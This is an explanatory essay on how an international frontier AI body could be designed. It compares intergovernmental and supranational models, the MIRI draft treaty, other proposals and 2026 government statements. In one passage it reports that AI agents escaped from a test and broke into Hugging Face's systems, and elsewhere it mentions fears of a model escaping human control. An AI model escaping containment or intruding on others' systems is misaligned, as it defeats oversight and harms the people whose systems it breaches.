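# Intergovernmental and Supranational Designs for an International Frontier AI Body

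## What makes an international body intergovernmental or supranational

An international frontier AI body is a proposed organisation through which states would jointly assess, and perhaps control, the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from a scientific panel to an agency that could stop a company from building a model. Whatever the body's tasks, its founding states must specify in the charter who makes decisions and whom those decisions bind. In an intergovernmental body, member governments make the decisions, and no member takes on a new obligation it has refused. In a supranational body, either a majority of members or a group of officials who take no instructions from governments makes decisions that bind even the members that disagree. Some of these decisions may also bind companies directly.

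The choice between an intergovernmental and a supranational body matters most when the one state that could easily stop an activity does not want to. Suppose a company plans a training run, the long computation on thousands of specialised chips that produces a new model. The international body's technical staff conclude that the model could be dangerous, but the host state, which has authority over the company, has read the same evidence, disagrees, and does not want to stop the run.

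The body could learn of such a run in several ways. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, proposes closer scrutiny if a run uses more than an internationally agreed amount of computing power, chips run in a pattern that does not match the declared work, a scheduled report does not arrive, or a credible third party reports a breach.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and a few more in China. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, point out that people can use a model far from the country that produced it, for instance to write malicious code or design dangerous chemicals, and that an accident in a high-stakes use could also have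 consequences abroad. They conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that regulates. They also expect states to hold back on regulation because the geopolitical rewards of fast development are large. A domestic regulator has authority over companies on its own territory but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, limited reach beyond it. A government that fears a foreign training run therefore has to persuade or pressure the host state, or have agreed with it in advance on how to decide such cases.

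### A three-question test

Scholars have distinguished the two models in roughly the same way since the 1950s and 1960s. *International Authority* (Hooghe, 2017) traces the distinction to Ernst Haas and Inis Claude, two founders of the study of international organisation. In Haas's account, national delegates make intergovernmental decisions under instruction, usually unanimously, with help from a secretariat that has minimal powers. Claude considered an organisation supranational when it had largely freed itself from the control of national governments.

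In 2001, Amitai Etzioni divided supranationality into three elements, which are easier to check a draft charter against. According to Hooghe, the first is that a governing body not made up of national representatives makes the decisions and follows its own rules. The second is that member nations must follow its rulings, and the third is that they give up some sovereignty as a result.

The trouble with the surrender of sovereignty is that nobody can find it in a treaty clause, because it follows from the other two elements. Lawyers offer something more tangible. Blokker and Schermers, whom Hooghe also cites, hold that a supranational organisation can bind people and groups inside a member state as well as the state itself, while an intergovernmental one acts only by or through its members. Putting that in place of Etzioni's last element gives three questions to ask about any power in a charter:

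1. Who decides: national delegates acting on instructions, or officials who take none?
2. Does the decision bind a state that opposed it?
3. Does the decision bind companies directly, or only through their governments?

A power is plainly intergovernmental if national delegates decide, dissenting states are not bound, and companies answer only to their own governments. It is plainly supranational if independent officials issue orders that bind both dissenting states and companies. Many real institutions are mixed. The United Nations Security Council consists of national delegates, yet its resolutions on peace and security can bind every UN member, including those without a seat on the Council. It cannot bind any of its five permanent members against their will, because each has a veto. Whether a dissenting state is bound can therefore vary from state to state within one organ. International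 courts differ in whether their authority reaches private parties directly. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, note that the International Court of Justice has binding authority only over disputes between states, whereas the International Criminal Court can imprison individuals.

Scholars disagree about whether majority voting among national delegates is supranational. Andersson, writing about Sweden's membership of the European Union, reports that many researchers include majority voting in their definition of supranationalism and that others reject this outright. Etzioni's definition would seem to exclude it, since the voters are national representatives. But a host state that loses a vote about its own company has an obligation it refused, and it will care little that the voters were national delegates. When drafting a charter, the question of whether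 a state can be bound against its will should carry the most weight, so a majority vote that binds the losing states belongs on the supranational side.

Decisions can also bind members to different degrees. In the scheme Hooghe uses to score organisations, a decision is non-binding if objections from one or several countries can postpone or annul it. It is partially binding if a single member can opt out while the decision holds for everyone else. Partial bindingness works reasonably well for a technical standard, which the other members can follow without the objector. It would be nearly useless for the training run, because the state most likely to opt out is the only one whose compliance matters.

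### Delegation and pooling

A state can lose control of a decision through delegation or pooling. Delegation gives the decision to an independent official, secretariat, commission or court, while pooling puts it to a joint vote in which any member state can be outvoted.

It would be natural to expect the two to go together, with "strong" organisations having plenty of both. They mostly don't. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, scored 72 organisations on each as of 2010 and found a correlation of 0.02, which is to say none. Their examples make the result easier to believe:

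- The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, pools a lot and delegates very little. Its Assembly and Council adopt regulations and conventions by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 mostly provides secretarial support. (The majority does not have the last word. Members still ratify conventions, although since 1972 the organisation has routinely counted silence as ratification unless a state objects in time.)
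- The Andean Community, a bloc of South American countries, does the reverse. Its secretariat drafts legislation, prepares the budget and can take member states to the Andean Court, while the members have kept a national veto over final decisions.
- The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scores zero on both. Its members decide everything by consensus, and its conventions bind only the states that ratify them.

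Delegation and pooling expose a state to different risks. Officials with delegated power may pursue their own agenda, so a government worried about this will want control over appointments, a right of recall or a court that can overturn their decisions. Under pooling, a state may be outvoted by the other members. A government concerned about that will bargain over voting thresholds and vote weights, but these do not protect it against a director-general with wide discretion.

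Some scholars do not separate pooling from delegation. Bradley and Kelley define international delegation as at least two states authorising an international body to decide or act. They count a council of states as such a body, which makes pooling a kind of delegation. Their reasoning is sound up to a point, because a state that accepts majority decisions has handed over authority, whoever receives it. However, Abbott and Biersteker (2024), in *Soft Pooling*, complain that scholars often conflate the two, and they describe informal organisations in which states make decisions collectively without delegating anything. The narrower definition of delegation is more practical for drafting a charter, because it separates two risks that call for different clauses.

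Hooghe and Marks also found that organisations with many members tend to delegate and pool more, while those with a broad range of policies tend to delegate more and pool less. A body confined to frontier AI would have a narrow remit, so if this pattern holds, its members should be more willing to accept majority votes. This is weak evidence, though, because few of the 72 organisations deal with anything governments consider as important to their military and economic position as frontier AI.

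### Choosing power by power

Most international organisations contain several bodies with different rules, so it is usually unhelpful to ask whether an organisation as a whole is supranational. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a conference of all its member states, an executive council of some of them, and a technical secretariat. The conference can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Under the same treaty, international inspectors from the secretariat, who do not represent governments, carry out inspections on the territory of member states.

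A court's judgments can be supranational while their enforcement is intergovernmental. The judges of the International Court of Justice are independent, and their rulings bind the states in a dispute. The Security Council is responsible for enforcement, and five states have a veto there. Bradley and Kelley reported in 2008 that the Council had never enforced a ruling.

Hooghe recounts that the project behind *International Authority* began in 2005 by scoring organisations on a single scale of supranationalism. The scorers agreed reasonably well with each other but realised that the scale mixed up how many subjects an organisation covered with how much authority it had over its members. The later version records which body does what at each stage of a decision, from setting the agenda to settling disputes, separately for areas such as the budget, the suspension of members and policy. Bradley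 and Kelley divide authority into eight types, including making law, judging disputes, monitoring and giving advice, and warn that an argument about one type may not hold for another.

The same caution applies to AI. Ho and colleagues list eight functions that an international institution might perform, and *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts forty-nine proposals into seven models. Six functions cover most of what matters for the question of who holds power. In rough order of how far they intrude on states and companies, they are:

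1. Assessing the science. Experts report on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The reports oblige nobody. Governments may want a hand in the wording all the same: in the climate panel, state representatives and scientists go through key documents line by line.
2. Setting standards. The body writes rules for testing and safeguarding models, which states may or may not have to adopt. Voluntary standards can travel surprisingly far. Many states outside the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, follow them because they see an advantage in doing so.
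3. Verifying. The body checks whether states and companies do what they agreed to do. Ho and colleagues describe a range that starts with self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, passes through reviews of national regulators, and ends with inspections of large data centres. They expect agreement to become harder as the checks become more intrusive.
4. Licensing. A company needs permission before it trains or releases a model. Ho and colleagues put licences under monitoring, but the two differ a good deal in their effect. An inspector who does nothing leaves the run to continue, and a licensing office that does nothing prevents it.
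5. Punishing. The penalties could begin with public criticism and the loss of voting rights and go as far as trade sanctions or fines on companies.
6. Running its own development project. The body builds frontier AI itself, alone or with companies. This comes last on the assumption that the project replaces national ones, in which case states give up having a frontier industry of their own. A project that merely competed with private developers would cost members money and would otherwise intrude very little.

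A charter could give the first three functions to independent officials and keep licensing under a national veto, or do almost the opposite.

### The training run under both models

Suppose 16 governments in a 20-member body want to stop a planned training run, while the host state and three others want to let it proceed.

Under an intergovernmental charter that requires consensus, the technical staff send their findings to a council of national delegates. The delegates ask their governments for instructions and then meet. The host state's delegate refuses to support an order against the run, and that single refusal blocks the order. The sixteen governments get at most a recommendation, and the company starts training. The governments can still act outside the body by cutting off chip supplies or barring the company's products from their markets, if they have that leverage.

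Suppose instead that the host state and the three governments that sided with it give way. The council can now adopt the order, but it addresses the order to the host government, which has to stop the company under national law. If no statute gives the government that power, the legislature has to pass one. The company may also challenge the government in the national courts, possibly while the chips are running.

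A fully supranational charter changes nearly every step. The findings go to a commission of independent officials, who can demand test results and safety plans directly from the company. The commissioners hear the host state's objections and then vote, without instructions from any government. Their order binds the company directly and obliges the host state to respect it. The company or the host state can appeal to the body's court. The drafters need to specify whether the training run must wait for the judgment, since a slow appeal could easily outlast the training.

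Pooling is an intermediate design. The same 20 governments vote, but under a two-thirds rule, so the order needs 14 votes and passes with 16. If the charter also lets the council bind companies, the result is much the same as with the commission. Otherwise, an outvoted government has to enforce the order against its own company and may do so weakly.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for an Executive Council that needs consensus for any decision it initiates. Each council member can also veto the decisions of a separate technical body. A host state on the council could therefore block a decision by the technical body against its own company, while a host state without a seat would have to find a council member willing to block it.

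The international body does not control the data centre in any of these versions. The data centre stands on the host state's territory, and the host's police protect it. The host may also have a right to leave the agreement, but according to Hooghe, an organisation can have authority over a state that remains legally free to quit. The supranational order still changes the host's legal position. Under the consensus rule, the host can let the run continue without breaking any obligation to the other members. Once the order binds the host, it has to comply, violate the treaty or withdraw.

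## Who would hold power under the current proposals

Researchers have published several designs for an international AI body, and in 2026 heads of government began to ask for one. Some of these texts run to dozens of pages, while others devote a single sentence to the institution. Six questions help to compare them:

1. Who appoints and dismisses the head?
2. Who sets the technical thresholds, and who can change them?
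3. Who can stop a decision?
4. Who approves inspections?
5. Who pays?
6. Whom do the decisions bind?

Thresholds are on the list because they determine which companies the rules apply to. Several proposals express them in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to produce a model, so whoever can change the threshold can bring a large part of the industry under the rules or exempt it. Who holds power over each question also depends on what happens if the people in charge cannot agree, because the power to block a decision matters much more when nothing can happen without one than when the rules already settle the matter.

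### The MIRI draft

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is detailed enough to answer all six questions. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI is a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as one example of such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

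The draft would stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It bans new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring by the coalition of member states, and smaller runs need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, about four times what the ban would allow.

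An Executive Council governs the coalition, and its initial members are the United States and China. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General handles the daily work of tracking chips, checking their use and controlling research. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. Both steps need consensus, so either government can block an appointment or a recall. A Director-General who keeps one of the two governments satisfied is therefore fairly secure until the term ends.

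The Council also approves challenge inspections of sites where a member suspects a violation. It decides by consensus, and the article on the Council makes no exception for the state under suspicion. Read literally, the article lets the United States block an inspection in Texas and China block one in Guizhou. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's own intelligence gathering, including satellites and other remote sensing, so either country would still have some information if the other refused an inspection. Smaller members would have little, since few of them have comparable means.

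Only Council members pay for the regular budget, on a scale that the Council sets. This spares the other parties the cost, but either of the two governments could hold up funding for the whole organisation.

The draft is intergovernmental for the United States and China and, in effect, supranational for every other state that joins. The United States and China cannot be outvoted. A party without a Council seat, as the Netherlands might be, must apply the thresholds but has no vote on them. The Council may invite selected parties to debate and show them sensitive information, but only its members decide. Every party must prohibit the banned activities on its own territory, so companies answer to their governments rather than to the coalition. States that stay out lose access to AI chips.

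The draft's rationale for this arrangement is that the two countries are the centres of frontier development and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties must consent to changes. The Council can admit more members, most likely states with particular leverage over AI development. Each new member would also have a veto, however, so making the Council more representative would reduce its flexibility.

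### What the two vetoes can and cannot do

How much a host state on the Council gains from its veto over the technical body depends on what its company wants to do.

If the technical body wanted to lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, the United States could veto the change. The old limit would stay, and American companies would carry on as before.

Suppose an American company applies to train a model with 5 × 10^23 operations, which requires approval. If the technical body refuses, an American veto of the refusal does not produce an approval, so the company still cannot start. If the technical body agrees, China can apparently veto the approval. The veto that protects a government from new restrictions would therefore also give its rival a say over its companies' mid-sized training runs. For a run above 10^24, the veto would not help the American government, because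 the treaty already bans such runs and both governments must agree to lift the ban.

A deadlocked Council therefore leaves the existing limits in force, but a fixed limit permits more capable systems as training methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the Council would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two to hold capability constant. Two years of deadlock would have the same effect as raising the limit ninefold. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, partly to slow this trend, so the effect of a fixed limit depends on how well those restrictions work.

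The Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. These emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

Cluster size is on that list because it limits how much computing anyone can do unmonitored. The draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A secret run could therefore feasibly cross the monitoring threshold, but would take impractically long to approach the ban.

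Researchers might find a training method that cuts the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, the gain that the draft attributes to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A run of 10^24 operations would then produce what used to take 7.2 × 10^24. To restore the old limit in practice, the Director-General would use the emergency power to lower the number to about 1.4 × 10^23, with immediate effect. If either government withheld its approval, the limit would return to 10^24 after thirty days. A data centre with 10,000 H100s at half their peak speed could then complete a run of that size in under two and a half days. The run would no longer be banned, but it would still need the technical body's approval, which either Council member could veto.

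The draft leaves open two questions that affect how much the Director-General could do with this power, though one added sentence could settle each. It does not say whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on day 31. It is also unclear whether the general veto over the technical body applies during the thirty days. If it does, the power would last only until one of the two governments objected.

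Outside emergencies, the technical body has some authority of its own. It keeps the list of approved training methods, and training runs above 10^22 operations may use only those methods. Its decisions stand unless a Council member objects, whereas the Council's own decisions need both members to agree. This lets the technical body decide routine matters that neither government follows closely. On anything that either government cares about, either one can block a decision, except where a small emergency power has been delegated.

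### Other designs

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work.) Member states would support it jointly, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else. A veto over licences would matter little, because no private frontier developers would remain to license. The important choices would be internal, such as who picks the director, who decides to train the next system and who may use it. The three researchers set aside the political feasibility of a moratorium and the detailed rules needed to enforce one.

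*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes an International AI Safety Commission to oversee limits on AI development, a joint laboratory to do research, and a tribunal to handle disputes. Separating the regulator from the laboratory avoids a problem with MAGIC, where an organisation with a monopoly on building the technology might also judge whether it is safe. Forethought, a research organisation, has suggested an "Intelsat for AGI", a US-led joint project modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, whose members voted according to their shares.

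*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) leaves more of the work to national authorities. Domestic regulators could require risk assessments and approval in advance, along with reports on data centre use. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips, would support the agency.

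The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would also rely on national expertise, but it would give the decisive power to an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and internal governance. The network would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. How far this departs from Belfield's plan depends on whether each institute could act only against companies in its own country, which would leave control with host states, or the network could vote to pause a training run in California over the American institute's objection, which would mean host states had pooled their control.

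| Proposal | What the international body would do | Where most of the power would lie |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Enforce a ban on large training runs and approve mid-sized ones | With the United States and China, each holding a veto |
| MAGIC | Develop advanced AI as the only permitted developer | With whoever governs the consortium |
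| *A Narrow Path* | Oversee limits on AI development, run a joint laboratory and settle disputes | With the commission, if its limits bind host states |
| Intelsat for AGI | Build AGI in a joint project | With the United States and other large shareholders |
| Belfield | Harmonise and monitor national regulation | With national regulators and the states that control chips |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Audit developers above a compute threshold and pause unsafe work | With the network of safety institutes, if it can act against a host's wishes |

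The last column gives a judgement of each design as a whole, and in two rows that judgement depends on a condition that the drafters of a charter would have to settle. Host states can remain in charge even if a proposal gives an international institution a major power, provided the institution needs their consent each time it acts.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a common objection to all the designs in the table becomes weaker. Any design would still have to settle who imposes the constraints and who can lift them.

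### What leaders asked for in 2026

Governments were far less specific than researchers. None of the main joint statements that leaders signed in 2026 gives an international body the power to bind a state against its will.

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the broadest request, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), during the opening week of the UN General Assembly. Over the summer, AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face. The Finnish president's office published the text on 21 September. The original list has 22 signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries the next day, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports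 that more than thirty leaders had signed by 30 October.

The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They were much more cautious about a new body, asking UN member states only to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

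Each of those three tasks is compatible with almost any distribution of power. Standards can be voluntary or compulsory. An institution can "enable" verification by sending inspectors or by publishing test methods for national institutes to use. The text does not specify what the convened states could decide, who would set the thresholds, or who would determine that a model had crossed one. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged binding measures. The mandatory testing comes closest to a binding measure, but the text does not specify who would require it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) was more careful, noting that the statement sets no thresholds and establishes no agency.

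The call's vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, and a first statement does not need voting rules. But nobody can cite the call as support for a supranational body, because a government that signed it could consistently argue for either the MIRI draft or an annual conference.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories. The absence of the United States and China matters most because they have authority over most of the companies a frontier AI body would have to regulate. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). At the UN Security Council, his science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised international control, according to The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Days later Trump presented a voluntary accord under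 which American companies promised internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent board oversight. He called the pledges "morally binding".

The companies were more receptive than their host government, at least in general terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. According to Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these measures would let an international body stop a training run. Aguirre himself wanted licensing before both development and release, but he asked individual countries to require it.

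Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. Nine governments and nine companies agreed to it on 9 November. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

The Paris text is more concrete than the September call about what companies should do. Developers committed to having mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, and to complying with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format and to work on early warning systems.

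The declaration would ensure that the company could stop the planned training run discussed earlier, but it would not give any foreign government the right to demand this. The signatories created no international body and went only as far as "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. Because the declaration's standards come from national authorities, an American company that signed would answer mainly to the US government, which did not sign the declaration.

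UN Secretary-General António Guterres has been the most prominent advocate of a stronger role for the UN. He welcomed the September call and, in his farewell address to world leaders, asked for the "responsible pacing" of AI. The Brussels Times reported that at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, he urged member states to establish a multilateral framework by the following year, backed by independent and credible oversight. "Independent" suggests officials who take no instructions from governments, which is the first element of a supranational body, but it leaves open whether their findings would be binding.

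Guterres can propose such a framework but cannot create one, and he is about to leave office. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical for that reason. The Security Council recommends the candidate, and the United States and China can each veto its recommendation, so both have a say in whether the next Secretary-General pursues the idea.

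Others have argued from precedent. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, pointed to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that states have already governed. But the institutions behind these examples are very different. International inspectors enter nuclear plants, while the World Health Organization relies heavily on what governments choose to report. The precedents therefore support creating an institution better than they support any particular design.

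The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's coming presidency of the G20, according to Stanciuc. The G20 has the advantage of including all six large countries missing from the September list. But it works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat, so any agreement with binding powers would need a separate treaty and staff.

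### The forums that already exist

The United States and China, the two countries that would sit on the MIRI draft's Executive Council, agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September. The Indian Express reported that a dialogue was due in November. The channel lets each government tell the other about an incident but gives neither any say over the other's companies. Still, an agreement like the MIRI draft would depend on working contact between the two governments, and it would be hard to build without a habit of exchanging information about accidents.

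In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. He presented it as a way to coordinate fragmented national approaches and spread access to AI, particularly in developing countries. The announcement specified no power to inspect or stop a developer. States that worry more about being denied access to AI than about a dangerous training run may prefer this organisation to one that inspects developers, so a body for frontier AI might have to compete with it for members.

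The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 researchers and published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first meeting in Geneva a week later. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) explains that the panel assembles the evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. Neither body can oblige a state or a company to do anything.

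The panel has nevertheless issued warnings. In July it cautioned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it was too late to act, and in September, after the Hugging Face break-in, it described current safeguards as "unravelling". Publishing is the panel's only power. It gives the panel some influence over what governments worry about, but no way to obtain a company's internal test results if the company withholds them.

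Giving these bodies more authority would require agreement among states that disagree on many other issues. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that finding agreement among 193 members is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The UN launched another body the same week, the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. It aims to widen access to AI and build trust, and has no regulatory role.

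UN talks on cybersecurity show how slowly a consensus forum can move. The Indian Express reports that a UN expert group first met in 2004 but did not produce its eleven voluntary norms until 2015. The next round ended in deadlock, and the General Assembly then set up two competing groups, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same eleven norms in 2021. A permanent mechanism has since followed, but its results are still not binding.

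The newspaper's columnist sensibly concludes that AI needs something faster and that China has to be part of it. He or she recommends binding national law for the laboratories, agreed capability thresholds, compulsory incident reporting, a scientific body and, for the most capable systems, international verification based on monitoring compute. The columnist suggests that the September call comes close to this, which seems too generous. The leaders mentioned standards, verification and thresholds, but did not commit to binding law or mention compute.

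In the meantime, host governments make the decisions. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) observes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and that the UN deals almost entirely with the use of AI rather than its production. Britain and the United States test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and the other UN members have no comparable access. Accascina also reports that in 2026 the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then two weeks later allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it again. The White House made both decisions, and European officials could do little more than express frustration.

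## Which powers to delegate, and the arguments for and against

Host governments make most of the decisions about frontier AI today, and each of them would need a reason to hand any over. The usual case for delegation has four premises:

1. States would all gain by holding back together from the most dangerous AI development.
2. Each state is tempted to go ahead while the others hold back.
3. Governments bargain too slowly to settle every case as it arises.
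4. An independent body makes their promises to each other believable.

Those who would leave decisions to bargaining between governments reply that only host states can make companies comply, and that host states will not let others outvote them on security. They add that officials may drift from their mandate, and that a body able to halt AI development would be dangerously powerful. These claims could all be true, because one that is decisive for licensing may hardly matter for scientific assessment.

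### Joint restraint and the temptation to break it

A government that expects to win the race, or thinks the risks are small, sees little gain in joint restraint. One reply is that nobody can be very sure of winning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model had kept its place for a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. Such short leads should worry a company more than they worry the US government, since the lead mostly passed between American companies. But even a government that hopes to win can gain from restraint if it fears some outcomes, such as a model escaping human control, more than it values a somewhat larger lead.

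How strongly states are tempted to defect depends on the kind of game they are playing. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, compares the race to a stag hunt. Hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will settle for a hare. The more familiar comparison is with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

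Suppose two governments each get 4 points if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back while the other races. If racing alone earns 3 points, they are in a stag hunt, and a government should hold back whenever it puts the chance that the other will do so above two thirds. Inspections that raise its estimate from 50% to 80% would change its choice. If racing alone earns 5 points, a government does better by racing even when it is certain the other will hold back, so the agreement also needs a penalty of more than 1 point for racing.

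Landemore and Tang believe that the race between companies and the race between Washington and Beijing are both more like stag hunts than prisoner's dilemmas. They may well be right about the companies, but a government that expects a decisive military advantage from winning the race would value racing alone above mutual restraint, and its rivals cannot see what it expects. The drafters of a charter do not have to settle which game governments are playing, because inspections help in both, even if they are not sufficient in a prisoner's dilemma. The essay also points out that evaluators chosen by the laboratories, who judge by the laboratories' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government. Inspectors who answer to neither side might, which is a fairly strong reason to delegate at least inspection.

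### Promises that outlast a government

Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist at Princeton, explains delegation as a choice that governments control. In his theory of European integration, liberal intergovernmentalism, governments first decide what they want, based mostly on economic interests at home. They then bargain, and those that need a deal least get the best terms. Finally, they choose institutions that make it harder for any of them to go back on the bargain, and they delegate to these institutions because a government's promise is worth more to others when it cannot easily break it.

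American AI policy is an example of the problem. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of some advanced models in January 2025. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. A Chinese negotiator would have to expect the same of any American promise that rested on presidential policy alone, and an American negotiator has no better guarantee from Beijing.

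*Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the party granting it, the principal, must be able to revoke. But if a state can take the power back whenever it likes, delegation adds little to the credibility of its promise. Requiring states to agree before revoking the power reduces this problem. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China can recall the Director-General only together, so neither can remove an official on its own for ruling against it. Either could still withdraw from the treaty, but only openly. This arrangement probably makes a promise believable when the temptation to break it is moderate, but it would not restrain a government that thought it was months away from permanent military superiority.

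It is also unclear how far Moravcsik's theory applies beyond European integration. Moravcsik (2018), in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe*, defends it as the baseline theory of that process, and Jupille and Parsons (2022), in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*, agree that it has been the usual point of reference for three decades. But the summary of the theory they quote lists commercial advantage first among the causes. The European governments were mostly allies making rules for a shared market. Their record explains why rivals might want to bind themselves, but it is poor evidence that military rivals will do so.

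Ernst Haas gave the officials themselves a larger role. He described a process he called spillover, in which governments hand over one function and the officials who perform it run into problems they cannot solve without authority over neighbouring functions. Companies and trade unions begin to lobby the new institution and then support its requests for more power. The standard example is the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952. Its officials built coalitions for the broader economic community that followed. Moravcsik and his supporters reply that governments built each institution because their economies had become closely entangled.

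An AI body could grow in a similar way. Incident reports need common definitions, common definitions encourage common tests, and testers need access to the models. Someone who wants a strong body would therefore start small, but a host government can foresee the same growth and refuse the first step. A clause allowing new powers only by treaty amendment would calm such fears, but it would also prevent the growth that Haas predicted.

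### How much time delegation saves

The argument from speed is easier to test, because there are records of how long treaty amendments took to enter into force. An amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took from July 2005 to May 2016. The Doha Amendment, which extended the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, took from December 2012 to the end of 2020. The Kigali Amendment, which added a group of greenhouse gases to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, required only twenty ratifications and took from October 2016 to January 2019.

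The Montreal Protocol also has a faster procedure for tightening limits on gases it already covers. A qualified majority of its members can adopt the change, which binds all members without ratification six months after they receive formal notice.

| Procedure | Time from adoption or notice to entry into force | Equivalent in median tenures of a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the nuclear material convention | 565 weeks | 81 |
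| Doha Amendment | 421 weeks | 60 |
| Kigali Amendment | 115 weeks | 16 |
| Adjustment under the Montreal Protocol | 26 weeks | 4 |

The first three figures leave out the negotiations, so they flatter the treaties. The last leaves out the wait for the members' next meeting.

These numbers also overstate the case for delegation because a new leading model is not necessarily a new danger, and most changes in which model leads would require no decision from an international body. Governments can also write expected changes into the treaty in advance, without delegating any power. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, the treaty can lower its limit by the same factor every January.

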